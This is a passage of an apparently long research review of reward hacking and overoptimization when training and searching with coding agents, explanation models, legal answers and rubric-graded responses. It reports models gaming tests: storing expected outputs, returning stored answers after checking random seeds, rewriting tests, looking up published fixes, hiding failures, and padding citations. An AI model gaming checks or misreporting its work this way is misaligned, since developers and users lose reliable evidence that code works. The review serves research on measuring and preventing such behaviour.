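Developers can also use visible tests to select programs without training the model. They sample until a program passes or they reach a limit of K attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and q the chance that it is an accepted error. If every correct program passes, the chance of ending with a correct program is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴷ]

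The first factor is the share of passing programs that are correct, and the second is the chance that at least one program passes. More attempts increase the second factor but don't change the first, so correctness on a single task levels off at p/(p + q) and never falls. The search stops at the first program that passes, so a larger sample can't replace a correct program with a wrong one, as it could with the learned verifiers for mathematics when a wrong answer scored higher.

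That ceiling can be low. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the visible tests are more often incorrect when they come from weaker models. On HumanEval, several models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

If wrong programs do harm, however, true reward can peak. Suppose that a correct program is worth 1, no program is worth 0, and a wrong program is worth −c. Suppose also that half of the tasks are easy, so that 50 per cent of attempts are correct and no wrong program passes the visible tests. On the hard half, 1 per cent of attempts are correct and 2 per cent are wrong but pass the visible tests.

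| Cost of a wrong program (c) | Best number of attempts | Average value at that number | Average value at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.34 | −0.61 |

Most easy tasks are finished after a few attempts. Almost all further attempts go to hard tasks, where two out of three programs that pass the visible tests are wrong.

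Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on HumanEval with up to 200 attempts per task. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was 5 attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At lower penalties, the models differed more. Accepted errors rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, which could therefore use many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

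The best limit therefore varied between models on the same tasks. It also depended on the harm a bug would do, which may be small in a prototype and large in a payment system, so two developers with the same model, tasks and tests could correctly choose different stopping points.

### How often larger tasks accept a wrong patch

Tests for repairing real software have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in open-source Python projects. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches and compared the behaviour of the passing ones with that of the official fix. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4 per cent), at least one passing patch behaved differently. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8 per cent.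 In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the tests accepted a wrong patch on 2 to 4 of 16 tasks.

Zhang quotes higher figures from an earlier version of the audit, 25 to 28.5 per cent of tasks across the two collections. Rajan lowered the SWE-bench figure after discovering that, on three tasks, every passing patch counted as wrong was actually the official fix.

Even the revised rates may overstate the problem, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on cases described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. Both models also saw part of the official fix, which a model in training wouldn't see. When Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown that part, it found a differing patch on 32 per cent of tasks.

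Rajan also checked patches that models had written to fix bugs and that developers had used as training data because they passed the tests. Language models reviewed the patches that behaved differently from the official fix. They judged 6.9 per cent of 873 patches from one collection to be wrong, along with 5.4 per cent in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3 per cent in a sample from NVIDIA. One wrong patch checked for the test's random seeds and returned stored answers.

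These percentages are lower partly because they count patches instead of tasks. A task counts as vulnerable if a single wrong patch passes, even if models rarely write one. The difference also suggests that current models do not exploit many of these weaknesses. Zhang's flat trend on short problems is limited evidence about how much a stronger model would exploit them in a long training run.

### How far hidden tests can serve as the gold reward

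Hidden tests make mistakes of their own. Let c be the share of a model's programs that are correct, e the share of wrong programs that the hidden tests pass, and f the share of correct programs that they reject. The measured pass rate is

c(1 − f) + (1 − c)e = e + (1 − e − f)c

Let e be the share of incorrect programs that pass the hidden tests, and f the share of correct programs that fail them. If e and f stay constant and add up to less than 1, the hidden-test pass rate peaks exactly where true correctness does, although the height of the peak is wrong. If training changes e or f, the measured peak may be in the wrong place. For example, suppose f is zero and correctness falls from 60 to 50 per cent while e rises from 5 to 30 per cent. The pass rate then rises from 62 to 65 per cent, which hides the decline. This is most likely when the hidden tests resemble the visible ones.

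Adding varied tests reduces e. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests reduced the average share of wrong solutions that passed from 8.27 to 2.11 per cent on a sample of 300 problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 80 times as many tests lowered measured accuracy on HumanEval by up to 19 to 29 per cent. But more tests can increase f, because a new test may run too slowly, use an input outside the specification, or accept only one answer where the task allows several.

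Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded accepted errors from the Qwen runs and could confirm only 48 per cent as wrong code. In many of the other cases, Zhang's extra tests had rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required a different convention or hit a time limit. The confirmed share fell from 69 to 60 and then 48 per cent as Zhang refined the rules for excluding such cases. Counting every failure on the extra tests as a bug would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

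The larger suite also missed some failures that the smaller one caught. About 1.4 per cent of the programs that earned reward from the extra tests failed the original ones, so running both suites would have caught them.

Language models can write more tests, but someone has to check them. In Rajan's audit, 65 of the 105 generated tests that gave a clear result failed on the official fix. A model was also asked whether new tests blocked wrong patches, and it was right only about half the time in the cases Rajan could check by running the test. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers kept a new test only if it was passed by the official patch and every other patch they hadn't labelled an accepted error. Two people reviewed 15 of the patches with that label, and one judged 10 of them incorrect while the other judged 12 incorrect.

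These checks describe the hidden tests at one moment, but finding a peak requires the tests to stay equally reliable throughout training. A developer can test this by having people review samples of passing and failing programs from early and late in the run. If the hidden tests are less accurate on the later sample, the peak they show may be in the wrong place.

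## Long coding and agentic tasks

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files and reading the results. It may spend hours on one task, repeatedly revising a program and rerunning the tests. This process optimizes the visible score, which can rise over dozens of rounds although the model's weights never change. Proxy and gold reward can therefore diverge within a single task as well as during training.

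Rounds of revision aren't independent samples, so the best-of-n formula can't convert them to KL. Suppose a program has ten parts, the model gets each part right half the time, and the tests show which parts fail. A model that writes whole programs independently needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get every part right. An agent that rewrites only the failing parts needs about five rounds. Only one in 1,024 of the model's independent programs is fully correct, so the agent's result corresponds to 6.9 nats, whereas the formula gives 0.8 nats for the best of five. If the tests revealed less, five rounds would achieve much less. A peak at 10 nats on chat prompts therefore doesn't translate into a number of rounds, and researchers count iterations or hours instead.

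### Large programs built against visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests include queries that do both. The specification requires such combinations to work, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

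Strong and weak models alike scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely and were lower for weaker models. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the *reward hacking gap*, although they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the features worked separately but not together.

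As with Kim and colleagues' measure of overoptimization in mathematics, a large or growing gap doesn't show that gold reward has peaked. Zhao and colleagues plotted the gap at each search step, and for two of the three coding agents the typical gap grew late in the search. They didn't plot the hidden pass rate, so the curves don't show whether programs got worse on the hidden tests or improved more slowly on them than on the visible ones. A large further increase in the gap must come from a falling hidden score only when the visible score is already close to 100 per cent.

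In one run, true reward peaked and then fell within a single task. An agent writing a C compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score. But a developer couldn't use 53 per cent as a general stopping point, because on most tasks that would mean abandoning a half-finished program.

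The method for choosing which program to revise also mattered, but its effect varied between agents even on the same tasks. With OpenAI's Codex, a tree search that explores several branches gave the highest hidden score. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, the same tree search gave the largest gap. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three search methods.

### The trend with code size

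Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so a typical run may not follow the trend. Code size is the length of the reference program, which may differ from the length of the agent's code. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21.

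The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But the longer tasks also had fewer visible tests for their size. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, about ten per thousand lines, and the long ones averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, about one per thousand. Most of the short programs were in Python, and none of the long ones were. The difference in test density or programming language may therefore explain the trend as much as length does.

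Zhao and colleagues tested the first of these explanations by adding visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. It barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help when the agent could already write the missing code and only lacked the signal to do so.

They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision. Its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents using tree search on the same task. Half of the hidden tests came from the suite that had guided its development, so the comparison is biased in its favor. Even so, a very large program doesn't necessarily have a very large gap.

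The size trend can help a developer decide how much to distrust a finished program's visible score. But it compares different tasks at whatever point the agents had reached, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop revising a given program.

### Faster code and better heuristics

*SpecBench* includes an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, as an appendix. In that paper, agents spent 100 steps improving a program's score on two other kinds of task.

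The first set was 43 KernelBench tasks in which agents had to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The second set was ten ALE-Bench problems, such as scheduling and packing. The agents saw their score on a few test cases, and the private score came from the full set of cases.

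The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score didn't. The share of such runs, the *hacking rate*, was 73.8 per cent on KernelBench and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench. They also calculated a *hacking gap*, the difference between the public and private improvements relative to the starting program. The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate of three models on KernelBench but the largest average gap.

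Some of the KernelBench cases may be harmless. If a kernel takes 2 per cent of training time, doubling its speed makes training only 1 per cent faster, and ordinary variation in timing could hide the gain. The run would then count as hacking even though the new kernel was a small improvement.

After 10 steps on KernelBench, the share of tasks with an improved public score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with an improved private score. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the results section describes them as a difference between success rates. That difference grows whenever another task improves only on its public score, even if no private score falls. The result therefore shows private performance falling further behind public performance, but doesn't establish that private performance peaked.

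The paper tests one remedy on two kinds of task, so the results can be compared directly. The remedy was to ask the model, at some steps, to review its progress and judge whether it was exploiting the score. The next table gives the hacking rate averaged over three models.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
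| After a step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each public improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each improvement cut the hacking rate by 19 points on one benchmark and raised it by 21 on the other. The benefit at 15 per cent may be chance, since reviewing slightly more or less often made no difference on KernelBench. A developer who tuned this setting on kernels would have seen no improvement, or made hacking worse, on scheduling.

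### Searching for better machine learning models

Agents also optimize during a task when they build machine learning models, training one version after another and keeping what scores best. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 72 hours on each of 30 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. They measured gold reward as the percentile each entry would have reached among the human entrants on the final test data.

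In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every candidate on the same data, and the agents never saw the labels.

| Scoring during the search | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By a separate program on fixed data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The researchers describe the first row as an early peak followed by a decline, which agrees with earlier work, but the averages fit a plateau at least as well. The decline after 24 hours is half a point, with a standard error of more than four, and the share of runs that won a medal rose from 46.5 to 47.5 per cent over the same period.

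Earlier researchers had blamed such declines on overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame inconsistent scoring, because some candidates won through a lucky split of the data. Entries chosen by the score that guided the search did almost as well as entries chosen on fresh data, and both kept improving, which supports this explanation. Luck alone might only slow the search, as in Gao and colleagues' result for normally distributed noise. A few candidates also had bugs that gave them perfect scores. These bugs are more damaging because no candidate without such a bug can replace one that has it.

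They also fitted a curve for the percentile rank P after t hours with N agents working in parallel:

P = 100 g/(g + 1), where g = α log(γt + 1) log(βN + 1)

They fitted the formula to Gemini 3.0 runs, then kept β and refitted the other two coefficients to Gemini 3.1 runs with one or two agents. The refitted formula predicted the scores of runs with eight agents to within about 3.6 points. This is encouraging evidence that a curve can carry over from one model to another after a few small-scale measurements. But the formula can only rise, so it can't help find a peak, and both models did the same tasks.

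Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found no peak in true reward under ordinary conditions. Agents based on Claude Opus ran searches of up to several hundred iterations on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. The agents saw only each model's validation score, and accuracy on separate holdout data followed that score closely throughout.

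A variant of the experiment shows why this kind of search is hard to overoptimize. The agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. After T attempts with j improvements, the validation data can have influenced the result only through which attempts were the improvements. The first attempt always counts as one, so there are C(T − 1, j − 1) possibilities. If the validation set has n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δⱼ the gap between validation and true accuracy is at most

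√(ln(2 C(T − 1, j − 1)/δⱼ) / 2n)

With 50 attempts, up to seven improvements, 5,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence overall, the gap between validation score and true accuracy is at most 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Since the best validation score never falls, true accuracy can't drop by more than two such gaps combined, or about nine points. In the experiments, the gap never exceeded 1.9 points, and the agents did as well as those that saw full scores.

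The bound assumes that the visible and hidden examples come from the same source and that the agent can't see the validation examples. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, that score exceeded the holdout score by more than 10 per cent at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Holdout performance stalled or fell while the validation score kept rising. For some datasets they had also shrunk the validation set or added wrong labels, so the 38 cases are weak evidence of how often this would happen by accident.

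The same bound doesn't apply to SpecBench, because its hidden tests are designed to check how features work together, which the visible tests leave out. Adding more visible tests of single features would make the visible score more precise, but the score still wouldn't measure how features work together. A developer therefore can't infer from hundreds of safe rounds of search on image classification that the same search would be safe on a compiler.

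### How the treatment of cheating changes a time horizon

The organization METR measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids.

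| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest may understate the model's ability, because the model might have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat. Excluding the attempts with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

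The evaluation covers one finished model, so it can't show a peak, but it does show how much the score can depend on how cheating is counted. If successive versions of a model cheated more often, the most generous measure could rise steeply while honest performance did not improve. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's exploit revealed information about a task's hidden tests, and tests that an agent can read are no longer a reliable gold reward.

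### Training agents on real software

Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning on bugs from public software projects. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, a typical task consists of an old version of the project, a description of the bug, and tests that fail before the official fix and pass after it. The agent doesn't see these tests, but its reward depends on passing them, so here even hidden tests are a proxy, and measuring gold reward requires another check.

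In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a monitor used the agent's record of commands to flag attempts that relied on forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. An attempt was a clean success if it passed the tests without being flagged. The researchers trained one model on the tests alone and another with a penalty for flagged behaviour, then evaluated both on three sets of software bugs.

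| Average final result | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed cleanly | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The first row is the sum of the other two. The model trained on tests alone scores almost eight points higher on the proxy but 20 points lower on clean success. Late in its training, clean success fell sharply while the pass rate held up. The run with the monitor did not have this collapse.

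This is the closest published example of a gold reward peak in agentic training. The Qwen Team don't estimate the step or KL at which clean success was highest, and no other study appears to have reported where the peak falls in this kind of training. There is therefore no measured value to compare with the peaks from chat or mathematics.

It is also unclear what the model lost. At the end of the run without the monitor, 38 per cent of attempts were flagged. Of the remaining attempts, about 65 per cent passed, compared with 61 per cent in the monitored run. The model may have kept its ability to fix bugs but used it less often, although it may have taken shortcuts only on the bugs it couldn't fix. A developer who cares only whether the final code works might then see a much smaller decline, or none.

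For the monitored result, the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the outcome, so shortcuts it missed would count as clean successes. To reduce this risk, the researchers regularly reviewed samples of attempts and added any new patterns they found to the monitor.

The first signs of exploitation may not give a reliable stopping point. On short coding tasks in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models tried to rewrite the tests during the first ten steps, mostly failed, and went back to solving the problems. Around step 25 they started rewriting tests again, this time successfully.

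*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a large training run without a visible collapse. Before training, the developers removed leaked solutions from the tasks and had another agent search for remaining exploits until it found none. During training, a grading model gave zero reward to coding attempts that it confirmed had used a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 per cent throughout, though this figure excludes wrong patches that passed weak tests without using such an answer. Scores on separate benchmarks for coding, office software and visual design rose overall, with some fluctuation.

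In a smaller experiment on code alone, Xiaomi's developers compared training with and without the grading model, which also ranked passing solutions by quality. With the grading model, the pass rate on a separate benchmark kept improving up to step 52. Without it, attempts grew longer until many hit the length limit, and the gains became hard to sustain. Long tasks can therefore produce a plateau that isn't caused by accepted errors. The developers also found that models trained without the grader increasingly hid failures and made unrequested changes to pass more tests. If the gold reward measures whether a project's maintainers would want to keep the code, it could begin to fall while the number of correctly fixed bugs is still rising.

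## Explanations and legal answers that a checker sees only in part

In many tasks between chat and mathematics, a program can check only part of an answer. It can check that a legal answer cites cases, or that an explanation mentions the right facts, but it usually can't tell whether the reasoning is sound.

### Explaining an access decision

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where a program can compute the missing part exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain the decisions of access-control policies. Each policy is an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks an agent's request to use a tool. A request has ten features, such as the user's role and the site that would receive the data, with 124,416 possible combinations. The prompt contains the request, the policy and the decision, and the model explains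 the decision in two to four sentences.

A program can work out which features the decision depends on by trying every combination of feature values. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever values the other features take. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. If a policy blocks all requests that send passwords to a public website, "contains passwords" and "public website" together form a minimal sufficient reason for blocking such a request.

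The exact reward compares the features that an explanation cites with these reasons:

P = the share of cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason

R = the largest share of a single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers

faithfulness = 2PR / (P + R)

An explanation receives a small penalty if it is too long or names the wrong decision. In the password example, an explanation that cites only the two relevant features scores 1, and one that adds six irrelevant features scores 0.4. The score accurately measures which features the model cites, but not whether the sentences around them make sense.

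Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven versions of this reward, each with a different defect, and measured how often each one misranks explanations. For 60 requests, they generated texts with known citations, from precise explanations to ones that cite every feature, and compared them in pairs. *Selection error* is the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counting as half. It is 0 for an exact verifier and 0.5 for a coin flip.

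### Four outcomes from one starting model

All the runs in the next table started from the same model, which scored 0.731 for faithfulness on 96 requests from policies outside the training set. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per step. As with the decimal sums, a step gave no signal when all eight earned the same reward. Where a cell has two values, they come from two random seeds.

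| Reward in training | Selection error | Steps with no signal | Final faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.09 | 26 | 0.865 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.07 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats related features as the same | 0.04 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.08 | 0 | 0.821 |
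| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.19 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.35 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outcome only: checks the decision word | 0.45 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Recall only: ignores irrelevant citations | 0.19 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.21 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The exact reward raised faithfulness to about 0.87 on average. The sufficiency reward, which measures how far the cited features settle the decision, lowered it. In the first of its two runs, the sufficiency score on the held-out requests was 0.940 while true faithfulness fell to 0.667. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to cite more features, going from 6.0 to 7.5 per explanation in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and received a perfect proxy score but a true score of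 0.55. The explanations also got shorter, so a developer checking for padding by word count would have missed the extra features.

The outcome-only reward mostly stopped providing a training signal, because the prompt already states the decision and nearly every explanation repeated the right word and earned full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, the reward did not distinguish between the eight explanations.

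Inaccurate rewards did no clear harm when they still ranked explanations in roughly the right order. With one rule missing from its policy, the verifier scored explanations far too low, yet faithfulness ended at 0.875 and 0.840. The training algorithm compares only explanations of the same request, so an error that lowers all their scores equally has no effect.

Arunkumar and colleagues describe random misreading as diluting the signal. That seems too mild for the higher noise levels, where faithfulness ended below its starting value and about as low as in the sufficiency runs. With ten features, misreading 15 per cent of features alters about 80 per cent of explanations. But the noisy verifier's score stayed below true faithfulness, so a developer would at least have seen a low score. In the decimal sums of Egashira and colleagues, random errors mostly delayed learning.

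It is unclear whether true reward peaked during the sufficiency runs. Faithfulness certainly ended lower than it began, but it may have risen first. The checks on held-out policies during training came every 25 steps and used only eight requests, too few to locate a maximum. Any peak probably came early, because the gap between proxy and true reward widened from the first steps, and the number of citations diverged from that in the other runs within the first third of training.

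Even a run with the exact reward collapsed to 0.401 under an earlier training recipe, which used a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of each update.

### What replicated

For the first set of runs, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted

damage ≈ β × s × u

where *damage* is how far a run ended below the exact-reward runs, s is selection error and u is the share of steps that gave a signal. The slope β was 1.81 for *optimistic* verifiers, whose scores are too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They conclude that optimistic errors do more harm.

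This conclusion depends on including u. Fitting damage to selection error alone, with the same published figures, gives slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. Most of the reversal comes from the outcome-only run, which had a large selection error but hardly any updates.

Averaging over all pairs may also hide the errors that matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best responses. A verifier whose only mistake is confusing good explanations with excellent ones could have a low selection error and still mislead a model late in training.

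Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two language models and several training settings. The same kinds of failure recurred. The sufficiency reward did damage in all ten new comparisons, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. Rewards that preserved the ranking again had little effect. The size of the damage didn't carry over. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. For the first new sufficiency run, the original formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the measured damage was 0.084.

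They tested several explanations, including the number of trainable weights and the numerical precision, and none accounted for the difference. Damage is also measured relative to a run with the exact reward, so these replications show that the model did worse with the faulty reward than with the exact one, but not that faithfulness peaked and then fell.

A change of task can hide the damage. When the researchers tested their models on five real public policies, the model that had learned to cite everything got the highest average score, 0.779, against 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. The differences were within the margin of error, but a developer who used these policies as the gold check would have seen no sign of the decline.

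None of the four faulty rewards tested in training on real policies did measurable damage. The task was too easy, and even the exact reward gave no signal on 85 of 150 steps. The sufficiency reward still had the same defect, but the model had little opportunity to exploit it.

### Legal answers rewarded for style

The access-policy rewards all had some connection to a correct explanation. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, instead rewarded only style. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of the answer.

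They measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three points in the first tenth of training.

| Step, of 476 | Proxy reward | Correct answers | Accuracy | Logged KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 | 0.500 | 0.0009 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 | 0.440 | 0.0020 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 | 0.333 | 0.0073 |

The KL figures look tiny beside those from chat, but they may be averages per token. Sahoo and Shenk label them only as approximate KL. Pinsker's inequality offers a rough test, because it limits how far a given KL can change the probability of any outcome:

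change in probability ≤ √(KL / 2)

If 0.0073 were the KL of a whole response, accuracy at step 45 could differ from its starting value by at most 6 percentage points. At step 15 the limit would be 2 points, so accuracy could fall by at most 8 points between the two checkpoints. It fell by 17. With 84 questions, the excess could be due to chance, and the logged KL comes from training batches rather than these questions, so the result is evidence, but not proof, that the logged KL is per token.

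If the reported KL is per token, it was roughly 1 to 1.9 nats per response at step 45, because responses averaged 136 tokens near the start and couldn't exceed 256. Accuracy had dropped by a third while KL was still well within the range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face's guidance recommends.

Accuracy may never have risen. Before training, 54.2 per cent of the answers the model gave on these 84 questions were correct. Its accuracy over all 84 was at most that, and lower if it left any unanswered. The 50 per cent at step 15 could therefore be slightly above or below the starting level, but there is no sign of a substantial gain.

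A peak at the start is what one would expect from a reward like this. Suppose that optimization multiplies the probability of each response by e^(λr) and rescales, where r is the proxy reward and λ the strength of optimization. Expected gold reward g then changes at first at the rate

dE[g]/dλ = Cov(r, g)

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses to a prompt. Gold reward rises at first only if better responses already tend to score higher. Before training, Sahoo and Shenk found a slightly negative relation between correctness and a style score that mostly reflected length. That score isn't identical to the reward, and they pooled different questions, but it gives no reason to expect an early rise.

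By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072, with declines on all 16 tasks. Almost all of the loss came from responses without an answer, since the share that ended with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 per cent.

The decline may simply have come from the program cutting off responses before they reached the answer. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, the reward kept rising with length past the 256-token limit, and by the end most responses filled the limit. If so, a higher limit would move or remove the decline, even with the same questions and reward.

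It is also unclear whether the model became worse at law. Among responses that gave an answer, the share that were correct rose from 56 to 66 per cent on the larger set, but only about 35 responses gave one. On the smaller set, the share fell from 54 to 20 per cent, but the 20 per cent was one correct answer out of five.

### Rubrics for medicine and science

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt, such as "states that the condition is rare after age 7". A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric covers much more than a count of citations does, but the judge can misapply a criterion, and the list can omit something important.

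In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics to provide the gold reward. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

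| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge typically gave credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or when it was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

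A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself imply a peak, but with the weak judge, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed level. The model and the questions were the same, so the judge alone determined whether the score peaked within 450 steps.

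With the weak judge, the panel's medical score was highest at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model, step 200 for the 14-billion model and step 400 for the 32-billion model. The largest model's run ended at step 400, so its score may not have peaked. The curves were also flat near the top. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward instead would have lowered the score by less than 2 per cent, so the exact steps at which the scores were highest mean little.

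Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign of the peak that can be measured without an outside judge. They sampled responses with the rubric in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it in the prompt. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

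Even an accurate judge can't penalize what the rubric leaves out. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the responses of the model given medical training with the strong judge on 86 per cent of prompts. Similar comparisons without the rubrics favoured the original model on 78 per cent. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, which a longer answer can usually do.

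The comparison without rubrics covers only the original model and the end of training, which leaves open whether overall quality rose first.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the controlled comparison of tasks that was missing for summaries and dialogue. Yang, Guo and colleagues used the same starting models, training algorithm, weak judge and gold judge for medicine and science, and tested every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. The next table gives the gold scores.

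| Model size | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

For the largest model, the peak came at about step 240 in medicine and step 200 in science. These peaks are only two checkpoints apart, and most settings had a single run, so the difference could be noise. This result is some of the best evidence that a peak's location can carry over between tasks, but the two tasks are closely related, with similar rubrics and the same judge. Yang and colleagues also compare the peaks by training step, and the same step may correspond to different amounts of KL on the two tasks.

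The size of the drop in gold score from training too long didn't carry over between tasks. At every model size, the score fell about five times as many points in science as in medicine. Part of this difference may again come from a length limit, which every science response from the 8-billion-parameter model reached late in training.

Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single trick would always work. In science, the largest model fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5 when they left out half of the criteria, but the peak stayed near step 200.

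*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies which faults in a judge cause reward hacking by adding known biases to the judge, which makes it possible to identify when exploitation begins.

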